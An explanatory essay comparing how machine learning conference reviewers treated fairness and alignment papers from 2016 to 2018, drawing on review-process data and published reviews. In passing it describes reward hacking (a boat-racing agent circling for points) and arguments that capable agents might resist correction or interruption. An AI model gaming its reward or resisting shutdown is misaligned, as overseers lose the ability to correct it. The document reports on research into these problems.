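# Why machine learning reviewers accepted fairness more readily than alignment research, 2016–2018

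## The two research fields and how a conference paper was judged

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until late 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are the two leading annual conferences in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from data. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers in two young fields were trying to publish in the main tracks of these conferences, which consist of the peer-reviewed papers in the proceedings and exclude workshops, tutorials and invited talks. Fairness research, which defines, measures and tries to reduce discrimination by learned decision rules, became an established part of both conferences. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, with a focus on systems much more capable than those of the time. Alignment papers entered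 the main tracks mainly when they were written as reinforcement learning, a standard branch of machine learning. Explanations for the difference range from the mathematics of the two subjects to the people alignment researchers associated with.

### Fairness research: a bank and two groups of applicants

Much of the fairness research of these years concerned supervised classification. In this method, a learning algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes, such as borrowers and whether each repaid, and produces a rule that predicts the outcome for a new case. The rule usually gives a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or no.

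Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, simulate a bank that sees only each applicant's credit score, from 0 to 100. A repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so lending pays only if the applicant's chance of repaying is above 70 percent. The applicants belong to two groups, blue and orange, which are equally likely to repay but have different distributions of scores. If the bank applies one threshold to everybody, the orange group gets fewer loans, and among applicants who would repay, orange ones are less likely to get a loan than blue ones. If the bank sets a separate threshold for each group to maximize profit, the blue group's threshold is higher. If it lends to the same fraction of each group, blue applicants who would repay are less likely to get a loan than orange ones who would. A fourth policy, equal opportunity,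 sets the thresholds so that the same share of the applicants who would repay in each group gets a loan.

Deleting group membership from the data does not solve the problem. Hardt (2016) explains in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* that a combination of other attributes can stand in for the missing one. Hardt adds that a predictor is also likely to make more mistakes about a group on which it has little data, even if nobody intended any harm.

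### Alignment research: a boat that never finishes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what it does. It isn't given correct answers, but learns by trial and error to make its total reward as large as it can. A person usually writes the rule that assigns the rewards, called the reward function, and can write it badly.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by two researchers at the AI laboratory OpenAI, gives the standard example. They trained an agent to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the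 same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020), writing about the same game, points out that intermediate rewards, such as those for hitting targets, make a task easier to learn than a single reward at the end, but can also change which behaviour scores best. The failure is harmless in a game, but alignment researchers worry about the same mistake in a far more skilled system that acts in the world.

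OpenAI listed several possible remedies, such as letting the agent imitate human demonstrations, having people rate its attempts, or training it on many similar games so that it learns a common-sense reward function. In a related technique, inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm observes behaviour, such as recordings of people racing, and infers a reward function that would explain it.

Work on such problems was either technical or conceptual, and the difference mattered a good deal to how reviewers received it. A technical alignment paper contributes a model, theorem, algorithm or experiment in the terms of machine learning, such as an algorithm that learns a reward function from human ratings, together with its results on a set of games. Conceptual alignment work contributes an argument, a distinction or a problem statement without a standard theorem or experiment. For example, an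 essay might argue that a very capable agent with the wrong reward function would have reason to stop its operators from correcting it. A conceptual argument can later become technical if somebody turns it into a model and proves something about it.

### From submission to decision

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the review process. Four of its five authors had helped run that process, two of them as program chairs, so the team had complete data but also some stake in the result. ICML used a similar process.

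Authors submitted an anonymous paper of up to eight pages, excluding references, and chose one or more subject areas for it. The choice mattered because NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2018) let the organisers reject a paper outside the conference's scope without further review, and referred authors to its list of subject areas for that scope.

Next came the matching of papers to readers. Reviewers wrote the assessments, and area chairs, who in 2016 typically handled twenty to thirty submissions each, supervised them. Both groups looked through the submissions and bid on them, on a scale from "not willing" to "eager". Software compared the content of each paper with each reviewer's academic profile, and compared the subject areas that author and reviewer had selected. In 2016 the organisers combined all this into one number:

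$$\text{score} = 2^{b}\times\frac{s_{\text{affinity}}+s_{\text{subject}}}{2}$$

Here the two similarity scores run from 0 to 1 and the bid $b$ from −1 to 1, so the strongest positive bid doubles the match score and the strongest negative bid halves it. But of 2,425 submissions, 278 had at most two positive bids from reviewers, and 1,090 had none from any area chair. For many papers, the match must have depended largely on wording and subject area, and a paper on an unfamiliar topic could easily be assigned to people who had never asked to read it.

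Reinforcement learning was a special case in the 2015 assignment, where 50 of the 78 reviewers who named it as their primary area belonged to a cluster that shared few papers with other reviewers. Shah and colleagues found no such cluster in 2016, so at least that year, reinforcement learning papers were not confined to a separate group of reviewers.

Most papers in 2016 had about six reviewers. The area chair picked one by hand, two came from an invited pool, and three were submitting authors who had volunteered. In 2017 the organisers dropped the volunteers and promised at least three reviews for each paper.

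Review was double-blind, so reviewers and authors were not told each other's names. Area chairs could see authors' names in 2016, but in 2018 only the senior area chairs above them and the program chairs, who run the whole process, could. Reviewers could still learn who had written a paper, because authors were free to post their papers online before review. According to NIPS's *Opening remarks* (2017), the conference accepted 15 percent of papers not posted online, 25 percent of those posted online but not seen by reviewers, and 35 percent of those reviewers had seen online. The program chairs added that many hypotheses fit these figures. Stronger groups may post more of their work, and better papers may reach more readers. The figures show that some reviewers had a chance to learn whose paper they were reading, but they don't show that this swayed them.

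Each reviewer in 2016 gave four scores from 1 to 5, for technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. A 3 meant good enough for a poster, a 4 good enough for a talk, and a 5 worthy of an award. Reviewers could also flag a "fatal flaw", and 32 percent of papers received at least one flag. By 2018 reviewers gave a single overall score from 1 to 10, with 6 just above the line for acceptance, and a separate score for their own confidence. Written comments covered quality, clarity, originality and significance.

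The quality criterion was hardest for conceptual alignment work to meet. In NeurIPS's *Reviewer, AC & SAC Guidelines* (2018), the organisers told reviewers to ask whether "theoretical analysis or experimental results" supported a paper's claims. ICML (2018) required "significant novel results", either theoretical or empirical. A paper that offered only an argument would have struggled to meet either requirement as written. But NeurIPS preferred solid technical papers that explored new territory to small improvements on known methods, and the reviewer in one of its model reviews called safe reinforcement learning "very important" before criticising a toy experiment. Reviewers may not have followed this preference in practice. ICML (2020) later warned its reviewers that papers which formulate a new problem are "often very easy to criticize", because the community has not yet accepted their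 assumptions.

Authors could then reply, and at NeurIPS in 2018 they had one week to do so. Replies seldom changed the scores. In 2016, reviewers changed their scores in only 1,193 of the 12,154 reviews submitted before the reply period. Reviewers were also supposed to discuss each paper among themselves, but for 842 papers that year, no reviewer took part.

The area chair weighed the reviews, the authors' reply and any discussion. In 2016 area chairs decided in pairs. By 2018 each worked under a senior area chair and wrote a meta-review, a short explanation of the decision for the authors. The program chairs and senior area chairs then settled the final list. Chairs rarely overruled reviewers who agreed with each other. They either accepted or rejected a paper and allowed only minor corrections after acceptance, whereas a journal can ask for a revised version and review it again.

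An accepted paper at NeurIPS became a poster, a spotlight (a short talk) or an oral (a longer one). In 2017 the conference accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions: 527 as posters, 112 as spotlights and 40 as orals. An oral was therefore a distinction, but it did not depend on quality alone. In 2016 the program chairs made the final choice of orals partly to show the range of the conference and to expose the audience to thought-provoking ideas, which could help a paper from a new field. An oral at ICML did not set a paper apart, since Paper Copilot's *ICML 2018 Venue Overview* lists all 621 accepted papers, out of 2,473 submissions, as orals.

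Chance played a large part in how papers were judged. Shah and colleagues looked at cases where two reviewers had read the same two papers. Among the 30 percent of submissions with the highest average scores, the reviewers agreed on which paper was better about as often as they would have by chance. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore poor evidence of what reviewers thought of a field.

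NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers. In 2018, it published reviews of a rejected paper only if the authors chose to release them. The public record therefore contains reviewers' complaints about accepted papers but very little about why they rejected others.

### What acceptance was worth

In machine learning the conference paper is usually the publication itself, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews a journal article. Both conferences treated it that way and refused work that had already appeared in a journal or at another conference. ICML made an exception for papers presented at workshops without proceedings, which could still be submitted to the main track. This also indicates how little a workshop paper counted as a publication.

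Employers, doctoral committees and funders commonly judge a young researcher's ability by their list of main-track papers. Conference schedules add to the pressure to get papers accepted, because a rejected paper has to wait for another conference's deadline. ICML scheduled its 2018 decisions for about 12 May (ICML calendar, 2018), and the NeurIPS deadline was 18 May, so an author rejected by ICML had less than a week to revise for the other leading conference.

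Researchers in this position have good reason to choose subjects and ways of writing that they expect reviewers to accept. Some alignment papers may be missing from the proceedings because nobody wrote or submitted them. Counting accepted papers is not enough to distinguish this supply explanation from reluctance among reviewers.

### Timeline, 2014–2018

- **12 December 2014.** Hardt and Barocas hold *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the first workshop in its series, at NeurIPS in Montreal. One attendee, in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), is "super excited that this workshop happened at all".
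- **7 October 2016.** Hardt announces the equal opportunity paper, written with Eric Price and Nati Srebro, for presentation at that year's NeurIPS in Barcelona.
- **21 December 2016.** OpenAI publishes the boat-race example.
- **19 May 2017.** Submissions close for NeurIPS 2017. NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2017) names fairness, accountability and transparency among the conference's application areas.
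- **5 December 2017.** Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, speaks at NeurIPS in Long Beach on "The Trouble with Bias", as Data Skeptic's *NIPS Day 2* reports.
- **February 2018.** FAT*, a separate conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, meets for the first time.
- **14–15 July 2018.** The workshop that began in 2014 reaches its fifth edition, FAT/ML (2018), in Stockholm, during the last two days of ICML.
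- **2–8 December 2018.** NeurIPS meets in Montreal, for the first time under its new abbreviation.

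## How large the difference was

The claim that reviewers accepted fairness research more readily could mean that they accepted a larger share of fairness papers than of alignment papers. It could also mean only that fairness researchers published more papers, won more honours, or received more official recognition from conferences. The conferences' own pages show that fairness was clearly ahead in official recognition. They also provide a few facts about honours and a rough idea of the number of papers, but almost nothing on acceptance rates, which are the closest measure of what reviewers thought.

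### Papers, talks and awards

*AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) listed six papers relevant to long-term safety, two in the main track and four in workshops. Krakovna worked on safety at the AI laboratory DeepMind and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, so she knew the field well but also wanted it to succeed. In one of the main-track papers, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, a person teaches an agent the reward function through demonstrations chosen to be instructive. In the other, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause gave an algorithm for exploring an unknown environment without getting into situations that the agent can't reverse, which some readers would call ordinary reinforcement learning.

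A year later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), Krakovna described four papers on value alignment, all built on reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The agent learned from these choices to do tasks that a person can judge but might not be able to demonstrate, such as a backflip. Amin and colleagues asked how an agent could infer preferences that a person holds across many tasks. They proved that the number of mistakes the agent makes has an upper limit if it can choose its own tasks, but not otherwise. El Mhamdi and colleagues studied groups of agents that people may need to interrupt. If stopping one self-driving car also holds up the car behind it, the second car has a reason to keep the first from being stopped.

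The remaining paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), is evidence that reviewers did not simply reject alignment research, because NeurIPS made it one of its 40 orals. Krakovna mentioned several orals and spotlights on long-term safety that year, so it was probably not the only alignment paper to get a talk. In the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted. If the designer tested the reward function only in places without lava, reward functions that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it would all have produced the same behaviour there, so the agent considers them equally likely. When it later meets lava, it plans cautiously and avoids it. NeurIPS chose the paper for an oral even though, as Krakovna pointed out, such an agent might avoid anything new, gold as well as lava, and the experiments used toy environments.

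In 2018 the conference accepted a paper that came close to conceptual work. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considered an observer who tries to work out what people want from what they do. People plan badly in systematic ways, so the observer must also infer how they plan. They proved that many combinations of preferences and planning methods fit the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity doesn't distinguish the true combination from others that would lead to very bad results. The observer also needs some assumptions about what people value, and these can't come from observation. The paper presented as a theorem about reinforcement learning a point that a philosopher could have made in an essay.

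Fairness had prominent papers throughout the period. The equal opportunity paper was in the main track in 2016. A year later, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues defined a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different demographic group. They applied this definition to predicting success in law school. In July 2018, ICML gave a best paper award to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Liu, Dean and colleagues, who modelled how a fairness rule for lending affects borrowers' later credit scores.

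| Date | Conference | Field | Paper | Presentation or award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NeurIPS | Fairness | Hardt, Price and Srebro, on equal opportunity | Main track |
| December 2016 | NeurIPS | Alignment | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Main track |
| December 2016 | NeurIPS | Alignment (borderline) | Turchetta and colleagues, on safe exploration | Main track |
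| December 2017 | NeurIPS | Fairness | Kusner and colleagues, *Counterfactual Fairness* | Poster |
| December 2017 | NeurIPS | Alignment | *Inverse Reward Design* | Oral |
| December 2017 | NeurIPS | Alignment | Christiano and colleagues, on learning from human preferences | Main track |
| December 2017 | NeurIPS | Alignment | Amin and colleagues, on repeated inverse reinforcement learning | Main track |
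| December 2017 | NeurIPS | Alignment | El Mhamdi and colleagues, on safe interruption | Main track |
| July 2018 | ICML | Fairness | Liu and colleagues, *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* | Best paper award |
| December 2018 | NeurIPS | Alignment | Armstrong and Mindermann, on inferring preferences | Poster |

Papers marked "main track" may have been posters or talks, and a paper listed as a poster may also have been a talk, because speakers showed posters too. The number of rows doesn't indicate the size of either field, because for 2016 and 2017 the table includes every main-track paper in Krakovna's two lists but only a few well-known fairness papers. The table lists no alignment papers at ICML, but there may have been some.

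Fairness received the higher honour, a best paper award at ICML, compared with an oral at NeurIPS for alignment. This is very little evidence of a difference, because it compares only one paper from each field, and a single different committee decision could have reversed the result.

Krakovna's lists include two alignment papers among the 568 that NeurIPS accepted in 2016 and four among the 679 in 2017. She listed only highlights, but even if she left out as many as she included, alignment made up only about one percent of the conference's papers. Fairness very probably produced more papers, but how many more depends on what counts as alignment. If safe exploration counts, much other work on making reinforcement learning reliable might count too.

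### When each field got a subject area

The 2016 NeurIPS call for papers listed five broad technical areas and mentioned neither fairness nor AI safety under any of them. In 2017, NeurIPS expanded the list to nine areas and included "Fairness Accountability and Transparency" among the applications, where it remained in 2018 and 2019 (NeurIPS, 2019). AI safety first appeared in 2020, alongside fairness and privacy, under the new heading "Social Aspects of Machine Learning" (NeurIPS, 2020).

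ICML is less informative because in 2018 it invited papers on all topics related to machine learning and named no areas. For 2020, it listed fairness under "Trustworthy Machine Learning" and, in a separate sentence, encouraged papers on "ethical AI and AI safety".

Alignment papers could get into NeurIPS without a subject area of their own, as those in the table did, and the conference described its lists of subject areas as incomplete. But having one was useful, because the conference matched papers with reviewers partly by subject area. The conference's entry for *Counterfactual Fairness* has the keywords causal inference and fairness. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is listed under reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment. Reviewers who worked on those subjects could check the proofs, but they may not have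 thought much about why anyone would want to infer the preferences of irrational people.

NeurIPS listed fairness as a subject in 2017 and AI safety in 2020, but some of that three-year gap may reflect when each field organised itself rather than how welcome it was. Fairness researchers held their first NeurIPS workshop in 2014, three years before the conference listed their subject. Alignment researchers held a workshop under that name in 2017, also three years before the conference listed AI safety. Two cases are weak evidence, and the starting dates are debatable, since earlier workshops on reliable machine learning had already covered some long-term problems. Still, a head start for fairness could account for much of the gap even if organisers and reviewers had no preference between the subjects.

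The direction of causation is also uncertain. Organisers may add an area because they have already received many papers on it, and the new area may then attract more.

### Keynote, tutorial and workshops

Fairness was more prominent than alignment in the rest of the NeurIPS 2017 programme. Kate Crawford devoted her keynote to bias, and a tutorial on fairness in machine learning drew a full room. Organisers choose the tutorials and invited talks, so these show what the conference's leaders thought its members should hear about. They may influence reviewers later, but they don't show how reviewers judged individual papers.

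The main alignment event was the Aligned AI workshop, which succeeded the workshops on reliable machine learning and put more emphasis on the long term. Krakovna singled out two of its talks, both tying alignment to an established subject. Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, inputs that cause a learned model to make mistakes. An advanced agent might seek out such inputs for its own reward function and collect reward for the wrong thing. Goodfellow argued that it wouldn't be enough for the agent to act cautiously when uncertain, because an adversarial example can make it highly confident in a wrong answer. Gillian Hadfield compared reward functions with contracts. The people who draft a contract can't foresee every contingency, so the parties have an incentive to exploit the gaps, much as an agent exploits a badly written reward function.

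Alignment also came up outside its own workshop. *Workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a call for papers that Andrew Gordon Wilson circulated for a symposium at the conference, lists "Safe AI and AI Ethics" among its topics. Krakovna gave a talk at the symposium on how understanding a model's inner workings could help with long-term safety, for example by letting researchers check whether an agent represents its own off-switch and uses that representation in its decisions. Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed a keynote by asking how people would make sure that AI systems shared their values, since at some point the systems "might be smarter than us". A later workshop, SafeML (2019), covered both value alignment and fairness.

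Krakovna's impression after the 2017 conference was that near-term safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Her near-term category included the security and interpretability of machine learning as well as fairness. She was only one attendee, and someone who spent the week at safety events could easily overestimate how far the subject had spread. But her account fits the calls for papers, and it describes a field that was entering the conference late rather than being kept out by reviewers.

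### Why nobody can compare acceptance rates

To calculate an acceptance rate, one needs the number of papers submitted as well as the number accepted. NeurIPS and ICML publish the total number of submissions but not how many dealt with fairness or alignment, and reviews of rejected papers are almost all private. The ratio of accepted fairness papers to accepted alignment papers is

$$\frac{A_f}{A_a}=\frac{S_f}{S_a}\times\frac{r_f}{r_a}$$

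where $A$ is the number of papers accepted, $S$ the number submitted and $r$ the acceptance rate, with $f$ for fairness and $a$ for alignment. The proceedings give only the left side. A large value could come from more submissions, from kinder reviewers, or from both.

The number of papers in the proceedings doesn't show whether reviewers favored fairness over alignment. Suppose that researchers submit 100 fairness papers and 10 alignment papers, and reviewers accept 20 percent of each. The proceedings will contain 20 fairness papers and 2 alignment papers, a tenfold difference, even though reviewers treated the two fields alike. If researchers instead submit 40 alignment papers and reviewers accept only 5 percent of them, the proceedings will contain the same number of papers from each field, but an alignment paper will have had a quarter of a fairness paper's chance of acceptance.

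Because there were so few alignment papers, a single good or bad year is also weak evidence of how reviewers treated them. If reviewers accept each of 10 papers independently with a probability of 20 percent, the chance that they accept none is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. Alignment would therefore be missing from the conference in some years even if reviewers treated it the same as other topics.

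The conference's internal records would only partly help. From 2017 the organisers could have counted submissions under the fairness label. But until 2020 alignment papers were mixed in with reinforcement learning and other areas, so someone would have had to read the rejected submissions to find them.

### What the 2016 analysis could detect

In one published study, Shah and colleagues compared how the 2,425 submissions to NeurIPS 2016 and the 568 accepted papers were spread over primary subject areas, and reported "no observable bias" across those areas. If reviewers had favoured some areas, those areas would have had a larger share of the accepted papers than of the submissions.

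The chi-square test compared the two distributions and gave a statistic of 57.51 with 62 degrees of freedom. Chance alone would give about 62 on average, so the areas differed slightly less than expected by chance. The p-value was 0.60, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 60 percent of the time.

This is decent evidence that reviewers did not broadly prefer, say, computer vision to learning theory. It can't show whether they preferred fairness to alignment, because neither was among the 62 subject areas on the list. The closest labels, such as "Reinforcement learning", "(Other) Classification", "Ranking and Preference Learning" and "(Application) Privacy, Anonymity, Security", were too broad to reveal a preference for or against a small topic within them.

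Suppose, again with invented numbers, that authors submitted 120 papers under reinforcement learning, 10 of them on alignment, and that reviewers would normally have accepted 28 of the 120, including 2 on alignment. If the reviewers instead rejected every alignment paper, the area's acceptance rate would fall from about 23 percent to 22 percent. No test on areas of that size could detect that drop. The conference accepted no papers in one listed area, the cognitive science and neuroscience of language, and the overall test still showed no significant difference, presumably because the area was small.

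Equal acceptance rates would not prove equal treatment. If the papers in one area were better on average, reviewers would have to be harsher towards them to accept the same share. Shah and colleagues warned that finding no obvious bias did not mean there was none.

### The supply explanation

Krakovna's 2016 list gives some support to the supply explanation, that few researchers wrote alignment papers or sent them to these conferences. Four of the six papers were in workshops, and she mentioned two more that had gone to another conference that summer, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. One of those two, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, is about making an agent obey a shutdown signal, a problem El Mhamdi and colleagues took up for groups of agents at NeurIPS a year later. So at least some good alignment work was being published outside NeurIPS and ICML. But the workshop papers are ambiguous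 evidence, because some authors use a workshop to get comments on early work, others go there after a rejection, and the lists don't show which had happened.

Testimony about why alignment researchers stayed away from peer-reviewed venues comes mostly from later years. In an online discussion several years after the period, one alignment researcher said that these venues were slow, with a four-month turnaround considered good. They also had few reviewers with expertise in alignment, so reviews were often poor and focused on side issues. The researcher added that many in the field had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept, and had been put off by bad experiences there. Another participant, who worked outside a university, found that standard too hard to meet without a collaborator or teacher. Doctoral students spend much of their first year or two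 learning to write such papers, training that people who write essays for an online forum don't get.

These are a few people's recollections from a time when the field was larger, and we can't tell from them how many papers went unsubmitted in 2017. Slow reviewing can't explain much of the difference, since fairness researchers faced the same wait. The lack of training may explain more, because it would have affected the two fields unequally. Alignment drew some of its researchers from outside machine learning, while the best-known fairness papers came from people who already published at these conferences.

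The complaint about poor reviews is harder to classify because it explains a low number of submissions by how reviewers treated the papers they did receive. Suppose 20 alignment papers are ready for submission, but authors withhold half of them because they expect a bad reception. If reviewers accept 20 percent of the other 10, the same rate as for fairness papers, an analyst with complete data would find no bias. Yet the conference would have lost about 2 papers because of its reviewers' reputation.

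## What the published reviews say

The reviews themselves are the most direct evidence of what reviewers thought. Nine papers from 2016 to 2018, four on fairness and five on alignment, have 31 published reviews between them. NeurIPS published these reviews without their scores, and some reviewers revised their text after reading the authors' reply.

The nine papers are not a random sample, and NeurIPS accepted all of them. Suppose that half of all reviewers disliked any mention of machines smarter than people and got every paper that contained one rejected. Those reviews would stay private, and the published ones would look as friendly as they do now. A complaint in a published review therefore shows that a reviewer objected to something, though not enough to prevent acceptance. The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence that reviewers in general had no objections.

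NIPS published six reviews of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro, and three reviews of each of the other three fairness papers. One of those three is the counterfactual fairness paper by Kusner and colleagues. Another, *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), separates acceptable from unacceptable ways in which a trait such as gender can affect an outcome. For example, if women apply more often to university departments that reject most applicants, a user of the method may accept the choice of department as a fair reason for their lower admission rate. The last, *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), divides a gap in error rates between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

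Among the alignment papers, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 2016) has four published reviews. The other four papers have three each: *Inverse Reward Design*, Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (NIPS 2017), and *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (NIPS 2017).

The table gives examples of praise and complaint under six headings.

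| | Fairness | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the problem | Equal opportunity: "incredibly important and foundational" | *Inverse Reward Design*: "tackles an important problem". Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: needs "more intuition for why it is important" |
| Novelty | Equal opportunity: "highly novel". The 2018 causal paper: novelty "does not obviously meet the required criteria" | Armstrong and Mindermann: "novel and important insight". Human preferences: "rather incremental" |
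| Rigour | *Avoiding Discrimination*: "correct math". The 2018 causal paper: "a conceptual error" | Safe interruption: "solid theoretical investigation". Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: proofs "a bit hand wavy" |
| Experiments | *Avoiding Discrimination*: "No experimental results, not even synthetic" | Human preferences: "well-conducted". *Inverse Reward Design*: "simple toy" problems |
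| Realism | Equal opportunity: assumption of unbiased outcomes "a major flaw" | Safe interruption: "a very limited setting" |
| Clarity | Kusner and colleagues: "easy to follow", but also "should be much clearer" | *Inverse Reward Design*: "well written", but also "very confused" |

### Importance of the problem

Four of the six reviewers of the equal opportunity paper called its problem important or increasingly acute, but two of those four attacked its central assumption. The definition measures a model's errors against recorded outcomes, so it assumes those outcomes are fair. One critic gave the example of hiring, where a model trained on biased human decisions will learn the same bias. After the authors replied, this reviewer still considered the assumption "a major flaw", but expected the paper to start discussions and called it "a good contribution" for a conference. The other critic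 made the same objection and added that equal opportunity protects only applicants who would repay a loan, but found the methods "very interesting".

No reviewer gave *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that kind of credit. One liked the model but thought its value depended mainly on how realistic and important it was, which the paper hadn't made clear. The first example came on page 6, and the reviewer wanted a motivating example much earlier, along with "important real-world scenarios" that the model described. The same reviewer asked for more about King Midas, who in the Greek myth got exactly what he wished for and found that his food turned to gold. Alignment researchers often use the story to explain why a badly stated goal is dangerous. Nothing else in the four reviews touches on that danger, so it's hard to tell whether the other reviewers found the worry unconvincing or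 barely noticed it.

The same difference appears across all nine papers. Reviewers described the problem or subject as important, acute or in need of study in 9 of the 15 fairness reviews, but in only 3 of the 16 alignment reviews. Including praise for a topic's relevance or the value of a paper's contribution raises the counts to 13 of 15 and 7 of 16. Another reader might classify one or two comments differently, but not enough to close the gap. Part of the gap may come from how the papers were written, because reviewers often summarise a paper in words close to its own introduction. If a paper opens with loans and hiring, the reviewer can easily repeat that the problem matters.

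The three alignment papers whose problem a reviewer called important all date from 2017. *Inverse Reward Design* got the best reviews. One reviewer recommended accepting it as a "thought-provoking" paper on an important problem, another called the topic "highly relevant" to the conference's audience, and the third saw "real-world relevance". The third also asked for a better illustration of an agent that collects reward without winning a race, and suggested a race track on which the agent earns reward by cutting corners or driving over people. This example is more alarming than the paper's, so the reviewer probably did not dislike the subject.

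The example of self-driving cars did much to persuade reviewers of the paper on interrupting groups of agents. One wrote that the example "clearly illustrates the need for the research", and another called it "pretty good". These comments suggest that reviewers could find an alignment problem worth solving once they could picture a case of it. But an easily pictured case wasn't always enough. Christiano and colleagues' paper showed agents learning visible tasks from human judgements, yet only one of its three reviewers called the problem important.

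Reviewers of fairness papers also asked why they should care, but they were questioning a particular paper rather than the field. One reviewer of the 2018 causal paper found it "unclear why we should care" about the proposed criterion, much like the complaint about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Yet the same review began by calling fairness "a complicated and an important matter". A second reviewer called the topic important and then asked what the paper's overall goal was. *Predict Responsibly* (NIPS 2018) extended the subject further, to systems that can pass difficult cases to a person, and a reviewer called fairness in that setting "an interesting problem".

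Alignment papers had to justify their problem as well as their solution more often than fairness papers did. Reviewers' familiarity with fairness research can't fully explain this. In 2016 one reviewer warned Hardt, Price and Srebro that the typical reader at the conference did not know the concept of fairness in learning, but in the next lines called the problem "one of great importance". The reviewer knew about discrimination in hiring from ordinary life and didn't need the literature to learn of it.

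None of the 16 alignment reviews contains an objection to the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous. Two reviewers used the term "value alignment", both approvingly. One thought *Inverse Reward Design* offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem", and the other credited Armstrong and Mindermann with an insight in that field. Most of the others wrote about reward functions, demonstrations and learning algorithms, and didn't mention the long-term concern. This is evidence against the claim that reviewers were so hostile that any link to alignment would have provoked a complaint. It is only weak evidence against the claim that they were somewhat hostile, because authors who expected a complaint could have left the subject out, and papers that did provoke one may have been rejected.

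### Novelty and rigour

The complaint about novelty was strongest in the reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. One reviewer dismissed the method as a trivial extension of earlier systems. Another found the paper clear and technically sound but hesitated to accept it, because others had already taught agents from human preferences and the authors said their main contribution was scaling the idea up to harder tasks. The third wanted the paper accepted and believed it would "get a lot of attention from the community", despite its lack of guarantees and limited theory.

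These reviewers knew the earlier work on preference-based learning and judged the paper as a continuation of it. Two of them found the advance too small. One drawback of presenting alignment research as reinforcement learning is that reviewers then compare its algorithm with other algorithms.

Reviewers also compared fairness papers with earlier work. One reviewer of the equal opportunity paper noted that its central idea had already appeared in work by Barocas and Selbst, and was implicit in an article by the news organisation ProPublica about COMPAS, a system used in criminal sentencing. But nobody had yet turned the idea into an explicit measure, and the reviewer considered that a good step. By contrast, two of the three reviewers of the preferences paper gave it little credit for making a known method work at a larger scale. This difference may reflect a general taste among machine learning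 reviewers more than a view about either subject. A reviewer of the 2018 causal paper, which was also about fairness, thought it appeared "to just extend" an earlier result and doubted that it was novel enough.

Reviewers expressed clear doubts about novelty in 2 of the 15 fairness reviews and 4 of the 16 alignment reviews. Two of those four reviews concern the same paper, so the difference means little. In one of the other two, a reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann observed that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the first of the paper's two main results in 2017. The authors replied that the earlier setting was unrelated to inferring rewards. The reviewer disagreed and advised them to emphasise the second result, that simplicity doesn't help, as the new and important part.

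*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* drew the harshest criticism for rigour among the alignment papers. One reviewer judged the proof of the first theorem "either wrong or not clear enough" and did not accept the proof of the third. Another liked the general framework but found the proofs imprecise and the results "quite straightforward", and a third did not consider the theory particularly deep. None of the four reviewers recommended acceptance in the published text, but the paper was accepted. The reviewers may have given higher scores than their comments suggest, or the area chairs may have valued the model more than the proofs. Acceptance after such lukewarm reviews is hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee was looking for reasons to reject alignment research.

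Probably the harshest remark about any of the nine papers' authors came in a review of the 2018 causal paper on fairness. The paper proposed training a classifier under fairness constraints, in effect for a world where those constraints hold, but tested it on data from the existing world. A reviewer thought there might be a good justification, but complained that the authors neither gave it nor seemed "to understand the fundamental issue". Another reviewer objected to their description of what happens when an observer learns a new fact, explaining that the fact can change which variables are statistically related but not what causes what. The authors' reply sounded reasonable to this reviewer, who then quoted the submitted text to show that it differed from the reply.

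### Experiments and realism

Three of the nine papers had no experiments, so they can be compared fairly closely. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* is about fairness, and the safe interruption paper and the one by Armstrong and Mindermann are about alignment. One of each paper's three reviewers complained about the lack of experiments.

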